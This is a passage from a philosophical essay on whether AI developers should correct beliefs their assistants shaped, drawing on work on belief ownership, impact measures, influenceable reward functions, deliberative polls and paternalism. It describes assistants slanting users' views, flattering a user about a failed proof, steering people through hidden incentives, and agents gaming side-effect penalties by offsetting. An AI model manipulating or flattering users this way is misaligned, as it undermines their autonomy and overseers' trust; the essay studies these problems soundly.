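De Marco and Cyr doubt that a change in someone's values matters only when a manipulator caused it. If a freak electromagnetic storm had changed Sally's values, many people would still excuse her. All these cases concern responsibility for actions, so they apply to the ownership of beliefs only by analogy.

### Answering for a belief

Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge suggests a test that suits beliefs better. When someone asks the student whether she believes the city should charge drivers, she thinks about traffic, bus fares and shopkeepers rather than searching her mind for an opinion, and whatever she concludes is her answer. For Moran, a belief is a person's own when she can settle it this way and answer for it with reasons. By contrast, a patient who accepts on her therapist's word that she believes her brother betrayed her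 may have that belief but be unable to answer for it, because she finds nothing to support it when she thinks about him.

The student passes this test. So does the woman in the medicine case, whose reason is that the assistant told her the drugs were safe. Relying on a source that seems to know is ordinary and often sensible. If the developer retracts the statement, she loses nothing she would want to keep, because the retraction only tells her that the reason she would have given no longer holds.

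Moran's test supports premise 1 but makes premise 2 hard to accept. If owning a belief means answering for it with reasons, its owner should expect people to ask for her reasons and offer her new ones.

Any account of ownership must also leave room for ordinary learning. A pupil may not choose her syllabus, and she takes her teacher's word for nearly everything she knows about photosynthesis, yet her beliefs about it are still her own. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on what users think, without their full awareness, whether or not anyone intends it. The assistant in the essay case fits that definition. But the lack of full awareness can't be all that is wrong with its influence, since few pupils are fully aware of how a good teacher shapes their thinking.

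The pupil and the student differ mostly in what they know about their situations. The pupil knows that the lesson is supposed to change what she thinks, and she can ask what it left out or look in another book. The student thought she was getting help with her sentences. A human teacher can also put pupils in the student's position by quietly dropping one side of a debate.

A person can also own a belief and still find it hard to revise. Philosophers call people's control over forming and revising their beliefs epistemic agency, and they dispute how much of it anyone has. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) discusses Claire, who grew up among racists, came to believe that white people are superior, and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. AI could make it harder for her to change her mind. A propagandist might use it to target her. Her social media feed might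 leave out other voices, or an AI tool might show her a correlation between skin colour and success without the causes behind it, even if nobody intends the effect. Coeckelbergh argues that Claire remains free in principle to drop the belief, but that these conditions make it less likely that she will. He argues from the example and does not measure how large such effects are.

Claire endorses her belief and can probably recite reasons for it. Showing her the missing evidence would support her epistemic agency, but leaving her alone with the belief would not.

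### Beliefs as possessions

Premise 2 gets much of its appeal from comparing beliefs to property. In *Beliefs Are Like Possessions*, Abelson (1986) collected English phrases that make this comparison, in which people acquire, inherit, hold on to, cherish and lose beliefs. In his view, people also show their beliefs to those likely to admire them, take criticism as a slight on their taste or judgement, and avoid replacing a major belief because the new one would clash with the others, much as a new sofa can clash with the rest of a room.

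Abelson, a psychologist, was explaining why arguments so often fail to persuade, and he made no claim about anyone's rights. He also noted ways in which beliefs differ from possessions. Beliefs are free, people keep them after passing them on, and English speakers rarely talk of buying, selling or stealing them. Not everyone treats beliefs as possessions either, and he thought academics at least aspire to treat them as products of a shared skill, open to challenge.

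Those differences matter for premise 2. Owning a house entitles a person to keep others out because they could otherwise use it up, damage it or take it from her. Someone who drops an opinion after hearing a good argument gives it up herself, for a reason she accepts, so the person who made the argument has not taken it from her. If premise 2 applied to beliefs as it does to houses, a friend would need her permission to disagree with her.

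On a more plausible version, nobody may try to change a person's belief by bypassing her reasoning unless she has agreed to it. Without her consent, the developer may not flatter the student out of her view, slant her next hundred suggestions the other way, or rely on her fondness for the assistant. It may withdraw a false statement, tell her about the slant, or openly give her an argument. Her ownership of the belief doesn't rule these out, though there may be other objections to contacting her at all.

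The weaker premise is harder to apply than it sounds, because truthful arguments can also bypass someone's reasoning. A developer could turn the student against the charge with a hundred true sentences about struggling shopkeepers, much as Costello and colleagues' model promoted conspiracy theories with accurate arguments. She would again be judging arguments that someone else had selected to lead her to a particular conclusion. The developer avoids this problem if it shows her the omitted arguments, tells her that this is its purpose, and doesn't mind which side she then takes.

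Abelson's comparison is more useful as a warning about how people will react. He expected several things to make a belief feel like a possession, including publicly committing to it, suffering for it, explaining it and defending it. The man in the discovery case has already publicly committed to his idea and explained it to others. His belief probably feels more like a possession than any other in the four cases, but it also has one of the worst histories, because it developed through flattery. How strongly a person feels that a belief is hers is therefore a poor guide to whether others should leave it alone.

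Abelson also predicted that people value a belief more when someone threatens it. He offered this as a hypothesis, with indirect evidence such as an experiment in which people became more extreme after an opponent insulted them. He expected possessiveness to matter most for beliefs that people can't easily test. A bad meal is enough to change someone's mind about a restaurant, but the student may never find out whether the charge would have worked.

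### What a belief's origin is evidence of

If the developer tells the student that her suggestions were slanted, she has to decide what to make of it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen faced a similar question about his own education. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, largely because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which hold because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. According to La Vie des idées (2024), he was convinced that growing up with a belief is not a good reason to hold it.

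Such beliefs aren't necessarily irrational. A writer in New Left Review argues that few people would call their beliefs irrational merely because an opposing argument they have never heard might be just as strong. If they did, they would have to call almost all their beliefs irrational, since everyone's upbringing has shaped most of what they think.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) offers a way to tell the harmless cases from the troubling ones. An influence on a belief is irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Learning of such an influence should lower a person's confidence only to the extent that it gives her good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments that led her to it.

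Her main example closely resembles a disclosure of influence. In an experiment, a woman watches a short video and reads data about pet therapy for elderly patients. She finds the evidence overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her to explain that the video contained hidden cues for half the participants, that all of those participants read the data as the cues suggested, and that they can't tell her which half she was in. It would be a mistake for her to reply that the data really is overwhelming, so she must have been in the half without cues, because the email gives her reason to doubt her impression of the data.

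Suppose that people who find the data convincing without hidden cues are right 90 per cent of the time, and that people who saw the cues are right half the time. Someone equally likely to be in either group should be 70 per cent confident in her conclusion, rather than 90, because (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7. This lowers her confidence but doesn't give her a reason to adopt the opposite conclusion.

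Under Vavova's principle, people can hold beliefs without first proving that their sources were reliable. She rejects a requirement for such proof because nobody could meet it for all their beliefs at once. A pupil can therefore go on believing her biology teacher until something suggests that the teacher was wrong. On Vavova's reading, Cohen was in a worse position. He thought Oxford and Harvard equally good, yet one of them was producing philosophers with a false view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He might have had less to worry about if he had known that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic than Oxford's, and so more likely to sway students without good arguments.

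The student in the essay case has similar evidence, though it is less clear-cut than the email. The developer's test of the assistant doesn't depend on any argument about traffic, so it is independent in Vavova's sense. Whether it suggests that she is mistaken depends on why the assistant favoured the charge. If it did so because most good research supports the charge, the student was fortunate, like a pupil with a sound textbook. If a quirk of training produced the slant and could as easily have produced the opposite one, the fact that the suggestions convinced her is much weaker evidence that she is right. The developer may not know which explanation is correct, in which case it can tell her that.

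In the second situation, she might reasonably lower her confidence without changing sides. In the first, or when nobody knows which applies, she may be in what *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* calls a gray case, where learning about an influence creates a worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues in the paper that the worry can still give a person reason to act. The student could spend an evening reading arguments for the other side.

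Disclosure may therefore respect her ownership of the belief better than an argument for a replacement. She can find arguments about congestion charges in newspapers, but only the developer can tell her that the AI's suggestions favored one side. Once she knows, she can actually look at how her opinion developed and decide whether she objects, which is only hypothetical in Christman's test. The developer should also tell her which side the suggestions favored because, as Vavova points out, people generally can't correct for an influence unless they know how it affected them.

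She may reply that nothing influenced her. Most participants in the writing-assistant experiments said the same, so her denial is weak evidence. But the developer knows only the average effect, and she may be an exception. She may also have reconsidered the matter and kept her view for good reasons. The slant doesn't rule that out, even if it is partly why she wants to drop the subject.

Abelson suspected that tracing where a belief came from could strengthen it, because a person who explains how she got a belief is reminded that she has it. He suspected that defending a belief could have the same effect. An argument invites people to defend their beliefs, so neither disclosure nor argument is sure to weaken the student's opinion.

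In the discovery case, a disclosure gives the man a strong reason for doubt. If the assistant praised nearly every idea users brought it, its praise was no evidence that his was good. He may answer that he has gone through the proof himself and it works, a reply the woman with the puppy was not entitled to make. He doesn't have to rely on the developer's word either, because a mathematician who never spoke to the assistant can check the proof.

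## What undoing an influence would restore

A developer that wants to undo its assistant's influence on the student in the essay case has to decide whether to restore the opinion she held before she opened the assistant or the one she would hold today if she had written the essay by herself. These can differ because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to AI. AI safety researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to design agents that avoid disturbing their surroundings.

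### Penalising an agent for its effects

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns to act by collecting reward, a score for doing its task. If the score covers only the task, the agent has no reason to spare anything else, such as a vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study a remedy known as an impact measure. This is a penalty that grows as the agent moves the world away from a reference state, the baseline. At each step the agent receives

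r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, d is the distance between the resulting state and the baseline state s′, and β is the weight on that distance. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world also changes without the agent. In one simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the customer ate the sushi, the world would differ from the starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this interference.

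The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gains nothing by taking it. But this baseline can encourage offsetting, in which an agent cancels an effect of its own earlier action. In another simulation, a vase rides a belt towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

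The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The penalty applies to each effect once, when the agent acts, and the rescued vase is then part of the baseline. This penalty could miss delayed effects. When an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow with and without the action, compare the results, and penalize the agent for the predicted damage when it acts.

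### When cancelling an effect is wanted

Cancelling an effect is often sensible, even though putting the vase back on the belt is absurd. Suppose a household robot opens the front door to go to the shop. The stepwise baseline then includes the open door, so the robot has no reason to shut it, although strangers could walk in. In the initial inaction baseline, the door stays shut, so the robot can lower its penalty by closing it.

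The same difference matters more when a self-driving car approaches a red light. The car has sped up to reach its destination and will hit a pedestrian crossing ahead unless it brakes. Under the stepwise baseline, the car is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision then happens. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default and brings no further penalty, while braking is a departure from the default. The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the car has a reason to stop.

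The vase example differs from these because saving the vase was the agent's task, whereas the open door and the danger to the pedestrian are by-products of a journey. Designers can discourage the bad kind of offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, rather than for lifting it, so that the agent would stop earning reward if it broke the vase.

Beliefs can fall on either side of this distinction. A tutor changes a pupil's beliefs about fractions on purpose. Under the initial inaction baseline, an AI tutor rewarded only for her exam result would have a reason to make her forget what she learned afterwards. In the essay case, the student's new opinion is a by-product of help with her sentences. The medicine case resembles the red light. The woman is already taking ibuprofen with her blood thinner, and if the developer compares a warning only with saying nothing now, saying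 nothing appears to do no harm.

### Four reference points for one belief

These baselines were designed for vases, boxes and doors, but an invented example shows how they can apply to beliefs. A user's credence in a claim is how probable she thinks it is. Suppose hers starts at 0.50, and an AI raises it to 0.80. Without the AI, a news report would have raised it to 0.60. The evidence supports only 0.20. If the penalty is the absolute difference between her credence and the reference point, the penalties are as follows.

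| Reference point | Credence at that point | Cost of leaving her at 0.80 | Cost of correcting her to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Initial inaction | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Evidence | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the AI incurs the same penalty for leaving her badly wrong as for correcting her, and the penalty is smallest if it returns her credence to 0.50. This penalty would also have given the AI a reason to keep the news from her. If it had stayed silent and let her read the report, her credence would have risen to 0.60, and the penalty would have been 0.10.

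Under the initial inaction baseline, the penalty is lowest when her belief ends at 0.60. Correcting it all the way to 0.20 incurs twice the penalty of leaving it at 0.80. This happens because the baseline describes what would happen by default, not what ought to happen, to avoid penalizing an agent for changes it had no part in. An AI that brought her back to 0.60 would have undone its own influence but left her with the mistake she would have picked up from the news.

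The stepwise baseline takes her belief at 0.80 as given, so a correction counts as a new influence. The AI would have been penalized for the original influence only if it predicted the effect when it spoke. When the developer discovers the influence weeks later, as in the essay case, the AI was probably never penalized for it. The AI can still make the correction if it is also rewarded for the accuracy of her beliefs and the reward gained exceeds 0.60β.

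An outcome of 0.20 is best only under the evidence standard, which does not depend on what the AI did. If the AI had never spoken to her, she would be at 0.60, still off by 0.40 under that standard. The same reasoning would favour correcting people who have never used the product. Moving her from 0.80 to 0.20 therefore undoes the AI's effect of 0.20 and also corrects an error of 0.40 that she would have made anyway.

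A retraction differs from an argument in much the same way. A perfect retraction would remove the reason the AI gave her but leave whatever she learned from the news, so she would end up near 0.60. Getting to 0.20 takes evidence about the claim itself. When Costello and colleagues' corrections pushed belief in conspiracy theories below its starting level, they did more than restore the earlier belief. For a false theory, they also brought people closer to the evidence.

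In practice nobody observes the 0.60. Krakovna and colleagues mention that inaction could mean the agent takes no action or that nobody ever switches it on. Neither definition gives a clear answer for an assistant. If the woman in the medicine case had received no reply, she might have called her pharmacist, or asked another chatbot that made the same error. Under the evidence standard, medical guidance can settle whether two drugs are safe together, but no body of evidence gives the right number for a belief about whether a city should charge drivers.

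Absolute difference is also only one way to measure how far a belief has moved. Krakovna and colleagues use reachability, R(x; y), which is 1 if x and y are the same state and lower the longer it would take an agent to get from x to y. A penalty based on whether the agent can return to the baseline reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. This penalty would be useless for people. Nobody who remembers a conversation can return exactly to her earlier state, so a remark about spinach and weeks of flattery would both receive the maximum penalty.

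Their alternative, relative reachability, averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach every possible state:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Applied to beliefs, a measure of which states remain reachable would track the views a person can still come to, rather than the view she now holds. The spinach claim leaves almost every other view within reach. The flattery in the discovery case made it much harder for the man to conclude that his proof fails, and a correction could make that conclusion reachable again even if he never came to it.

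### Influence that runs through people

Neither inaction baseline deals well with agents that act through other people. Suppose an assistant would incur a penalty for deleting a file, and instead convinces the user to delete it. The stepwise baseline doesn't count the deletion, because by the time she deletes the file, her decision is part of what would happen anyway. Simulating the future would fix this only if the assistant could predict her reaction, which is harder than predicting a conveyor belt. The initial inaction baseline does count the deletion, because without the assistant the file would still exist. But it also gives an AI a standing reason to move the user in the numerical example back to 0.60, even if she has since worked out for herself that the answer is 0.20.

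A designer therefore faces a choice between a baseline that leaves room for manipulation and one that encourages offsetting. A mixture of the two might do better. For a belief, though, offsetting can itself be manipulation if the AI uses flattery or selectively chosen facts to bring the person back.

### Which version of a person should judge

Impact measures compare states of the world, while *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks which version of a person should judge an AI that changes them. In the paper's model, each person has a cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they rate the AI's actions. Those actions can alter θ, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. A person can therefore rate the same action badly before the change and well afterwards.

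In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories that would convert him. Before he converts, Bob rates the first exposure at −100. Once he believes, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, Σ R_θt, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone from the third exposure onwards. If only Bob's final self judges, converting him scores higher even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training chatbots, on people's ratings of finished replies, resembles letting the final self judge. A model can then score higher by winning the rater over with flattery, which is the fault in the discovery case.

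Bob's initial self is a better judge if he starts out sceptical. If he starts as a believer, his initial self's ratings favour keeping him one and drawing him back if he drifts away. Even a sensible initial preference can turn out badly. Another character, Derek, has always wanted to be a poet. His assistant motivates him to become one and he dislikes it, but his initial self's ratings still favour keeping him at it.

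Undoing an influence could also mean restoring the person Bob would have become without the AI. This corresponds to the initial inaction baseline, and Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person would have developed without the AI. But an AI that lets that version of Bob judge its actions can no longer help him improve on the preferences he would have developed anyway.

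The man in the discovery case may also want different things at different times. Before the first chat, he would probably have wanted to know if his idea failed, but now he may not want to hear it. If the developer persuades him that it failed, he may well be grateful, but he was grateful for the praise as well. A developer that justifies its message by his expected gratitude is relying on approval that the message itself would produce.

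Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule called ParetoUD, under which an AI may follow a plan only if every version of the person would rate the results at least as highly as those of doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI chooses one where no other passing plan would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The medicine case would probably pass, because the rule is based on what would really happen, not what the woman expects, and every version of her would rather have an unwelcome message than a serious bleed. An attempt to argue the student out of supporting the charge would probably not pass, since her present self may rate it worse than silence.

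In Bob's example, doing nothing is the only plan the rule allows. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in real situations too. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative and suggest that if no action is clearly good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice comes too late for a developer whose assistant has already changed people's minds, and doing nothing would then leave the influence in place.

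They compare eight such objectives, and each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Ratings alone are also not enough to determine which influence is acceptable. Suppose the AI got Bob to take up running, which he hated at first and then loved. His ratings could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy example, but few people would object to the AI's influence.

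### Removing the reason to steer beliefs

Another approach avoids specifying which beliefs are right. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by steering it deliberately. They give political beliefs as a possible example. Under a path-specific objective, an agent is rewarded only for effects of its actions that don't run through the delicate part. The designer calculates the reward as though the delicate part had followed some default course, whatever the agent did.

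They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stays on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it can still respond to the actual state of the world.

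An assistant built on this principle could take account of a user's beliefs when it answers her, but would gain nothing by causing or correcting them. In the numerical example, it would have no reason to move her from 0.80 to 0.60 or to 0.20. The developer could still reward it for sending an accurate retraction or disclosure, as long as the reward depended on the message and not on what she then believed. Corrective persuasion does not fit the principle, because its purpose is to change her belief.

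Choosing the default course raises a similar question to choosing a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the designer can simulate how the delicate part would develop under a trustworthy policy, apply a rule for how it usually develops, or freeze it as it is. If the trustworthy policy is to do nothing, the simulation is close to initial inaction. Freezing a user's beliefs as they were before the first chat would resemble the starting-state baseline.

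Removing an AI's incentive to steer users also leaves accidental influence largely untouched. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific training, on simulated recommender systems serving ten types of user. The simulation assumed that users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

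The method is therefore safe only where unintended effects are unlikely to do harm, a property they call stability. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are exposed to many competing influences. The writing-assistant experiments give reason to doubt this, although the assistants in them were deliberately biased.

### What people think after deliberating

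For questions that the evidence doesn't settle, like the congestion charge, a developer could compare the student's opinion with what people think after considering the matter properly. Deliberative polls try to measure this. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the resulting shifts in opinion as a standard for the shifts that AI systems cause.

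The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six language models and one of twelve topics from four earlier deliberative polls. The topics covered 65 policy proposals in total. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest discussed travel. On a scale from 0 to 10, the views of those who discussed their topic moved by an average of 0.94 points on proposals about American politics and 1.30 points on proposals about chatbots. Their average shifts tended to follow those in the deliberative polls, but the shifts among people who discussed travel did not.

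The one clear difference was that deliberation in the original polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on average, while talking to a model had no measurable effect on it. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the chats, but the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do.

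A developer that discovers a slant in its assistant could compare the slant's effect with that of informed deliberation. If the assistant had moved writers towards the charge and deliberation did the same, the student would have some independent reason to think the slant had not misled her. If deliberation moved people the other way, she would have more reason to reconsider. Agreement would not make the assistant's methods acceptable, because a model can reach the same average result in a very different way.

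Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match the polls, partly because a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. They add that experts have to select the briefing materials, that polls go out of date, and that all their data come from the United States. A further problem is that the polls report averages, so they can't show what this student would conclude after a weekend of discussion. Moving her to the average answer would skip the deliberation that gives the answer its authority.

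### Measuring a change of belief

A developer has to know how far its AI moved a user before it can restore anything. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work this out from a conversation. For the paper's dataset, PUPPET, 1,035 people asked a model for everyday advice, and in some of the conversations the model had a hidden incentive to steer them. Everyone rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then gave the transcript and the first rating to four models, including the one that had given the advice, and had them predict the second rating.

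The predictions were better than chance, with correlations to the actual changes of 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. But their root-mean-square error was 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. Adding each person's demographic details and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

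Without those personal details, GPT-4o predicted changes that were on average 1.3 points too low, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's predictions were 2.1 points too high and Llama 3.1's were 2.8 points too high. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no bias. Newer models may predict better, but even the models tested here might give a developer a tolerable estimate of the average shift across thousands of users, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. They would often be badly wrong about any one person.

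Searching old chats for manipulative language would not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues tried several existing tools that detect deception or manipulation, and the scores barely correlated with how much people's beliefs had changed. The best of them, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. A search could therefore flag conversations full of manipulative tactics that left the person unmoved, and miss mild ones that changed her mind.

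In the numerical example, the AI's effect relative to initial inaction is 0.20, or 20 points on PUPPET's scale, which is about the size of the typical error. A developer using these predictions could not reliably tell that user from one whose belief had not changed. Most developers have only the chat, so they would have less to go on than the models in the experiment, which were given each person's first rating. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the results are weak evidence of what a user still believes when the developer finds the fault two weeks later. The developer could ask her, but asking would itself be re-contact.

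## When correcting someone is paternalistic

Even if the developer in the essay case could measure exactly how far its assistant had shifted the student's view, it might hesitate to shift it back. Changing an adult's mind for her own good, when she hasn't asked for it, looks like paternalism. The same objection seems much weaker against warning the woman in the medicine case.

### What makes an act paternalistic

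The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by leaving it undone, if:

1. the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. that person has not consented to it;
3. the party does it only because it believes this will improve her welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

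A message correcting an old answer meets Dworkin's second condition for paternalism, lack of consent, unless the user agreed in advance to receive it. Whether it meets his third condition, that the developer acts only for the user's good, depends on why the developer sends it. The developer may want to protect the user's health, but it may also want to avoid a lawsuit or keep her trust, or it may think it owes her the truth. Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strict, since people often act for several reasons at once.

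A true message is least likely to meet condition 1, interference. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include threatening someone with force, lying to her, and withholding information she has a right to. A warning about ibuprofen does none of these, and the woman can still take the tablets. If an assistant that does her shopping quietly removed ibuprofen from her weekly order, that would meet all three conditions, because the assistant would be taking a decision away from her, without her consent and for the sake of her health.

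Some definitions are broader. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on her liberty, and an unwanted argument could interfere in that way. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the term "libertarian paternalism" for nudges, which steer people towards their own good while leaving every option open. Sunstein counts reminders and warnings as nudges, so the message about the two drugs could be paternalistic in this sense, but calling it that would hardly be a criticism.

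### The man on the bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case, in which a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill allowed others to restrain him briefly because he does not want to fall into the river. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an onlooker can't warn the man because he speaks only Japanese. Soft paternalism allows her to hold him back until she finds out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, she must let him. A hard paternalist thinks she may sometimes stop him even then.

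An onlooker who speaks Japanese can tell the man about the bridge instead of grabbing him, which helps him make the choice he would make if he were informed. Similarly, the woman in the medicine case wants relief for her knee and presumably does not want to bleed, so a warning helps her get what she already wants. If soft paternalism permits a moment of force for that purpose, it certainly permits a message. The developer also has a reason to speak that a passer-by lacks, because its assistant told her the medicine was safe.

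The bridge case also shows when to stop correcting someone. Joel Feinberg, who developed the idea of soft paternalism, held that when someone is not acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to inform her or point out a flaw in her reasoning, but they must respect any voluntary choice she then makes. If the woman replies that her doctor knows she takes both drugs and is monitoring her, the developer has done all that the bridge case permits.

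The bridge example is harder to apply to the student's essay. Her support for the charge may depend partly on how much traffic it would remove, and partly on how she weighs cleaner air against the cost to people who have to drive. She could be wrong about the traffic, as the man is wrong about the bridge. But if she knows the charge's likely effects and cares more about cleaner air, there is no factual mistake to warn her about.

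The discovery case raises a different problem. The man is thinking of leaving his job because of a mistake about his proof, so telling him about it helps him choose. But he may reject the correction. Tsai notes in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* that Feinberg thought powerful passions and moods such as mania can make an action less than voluntary. A developer could decide that the man is too excited for his refusal to count, and write to him again. If the developer treats every refusal as further evidence of his excitement, it will never have to stop. A clinician who met him might be able to judge his state of mind, but a developer reading his chats has much less evidence.

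### Peter and Claire

Mill opposed forcing people to do things for their own benefit: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" (quoted in *Paternalism*, a 2012 Pomona College course handout). But he thought a man's own good justified reasoning with him or trying to persuade him. Many later philosophers have likewise treated giving reasons as the respectful alternative to force and trickery.

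Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. In his main example, which Galley (2026) quotes at length in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Claire has a month to choose between offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake and doubts that she will consider everything she should. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, job market forecasts and accounts of how each profession treats women. He makes it clear that he wants her to choose law, and nothing she says could change his mind.

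According to Tsai, three things together are enough to make this paternalistic. Peter acts because he distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh the evidence in a way that serves her well-being. He conveys that distrust to her, partly by stepping in when she still has weeks to do her own research. And he intrudes on her deliberation, so she loses the chance to consider the reasons independently and make a decision that is fully her own. His intervention can be paternalistic even if all his statistics are correct and law would suit Claire better.

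The way a person offers reasons matters too. Tsai thinks that hedging, and acknowledging that the decision belongs to the listener, can make otherwise unacceptable persuasion acceptable. An AI system could easily behave as Peter does. If the assistant in the essay case sent the student twelve studies against the charge on the evening the developer found the slant, it would have collected the evidence, chosen when to present it and decided what she should conclude.

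Peter is Claire's father, though, and the developer is a company. In his later chapter, Tsai argues that people resent paternalism from a friend or relative mostly because it suggests they can't run their own lives, but object to it from a government mostly because they lose options. One reason for the difference is that a policy is directed at everyone, while a relative is speaking to one person. Advice to save more is therefore more personal from your mother-in-law than from an official talking about Americans in general.

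The developer of an assistant adopts one correction policy for thousands of users, but each user receives a message about her own conversation, perhaps in the voice she chats with every day. The correction could therefore insult her as one from a relative might, even though nobody at the company has formed an opinion of her. A public notice that the assistant had favoured congestion charges would be less personal, but she might never see it.

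Tsai also thinks friends and partners may sometimes interfere in ways strangers may not, because they share a history, know each other well, and have made themselves vulnerable to each other. An assistant with a memory may know a great deal about the student, but she knows little about it and can't hurt it by withdrawing her trust, as she could hurt a friend. So the assistant's familiarity with her is a poor reason to give it a friend's freedom to interfere.

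### What is wrong with Peter's persuasion

Some philosophers agree that something is wrong with what Peter does but explain it differently. Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that offering reasons can be objectionable paternalism. He reads Tsai as saying that such paternalism is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life, but argues that it is wrong because it goes against her will.

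The two explanations can lead to different conclusions about the same correction. Suppose the student has asked her assistant to challenge her whenever it thinks she is wrong. On Davis's account, an argument against the charge does not go against her will, even if the assistant has a low opinion of her judgement. If she has instead asked it to leave politics alone, an argument would go against her will even if the assistant had complete confidence in her. Davis's account is easier for a developer to apply in one respect, because users can say what they want, whereas nobody can easily verify whether a message came from distrust. But most users have never said anything about corrections, so the developer would often have to guess.

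Bondy (2024) argues in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, which means roughly that it interferes in people's inquiries so that they end up better informed or reasoning better. He also argues that what Peter does in the example falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If so, the example is weaker evidence that rational persuasion itself can be paternalistic.

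Galley identifies several things Peter does that persuasion does not require. He presents a mass of material at once, sounds certain, and won't listen to Claire's reasons. He could instead have thought only that she had missed a particular article, shown it to her, and let her try to change his mind. Galley argues that distrust, the expression of distrust, and intrusion all come in degrees, and that some distrust is unavoidable. If Peter were sure that Claire would find and weigh everything relevant without him, he would have no reason to say anything.

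An assistant can easily avoid overwhelming people, but it is harder to make it open to persuasion by them. The student can argue with a chatbot, and it may even concede, but if the developer has already decided what the correction will say, her arguments won't change the message the next user gets. A correction emailed from an address that doesn't accept replies is worse, because she can't argue with it at all.

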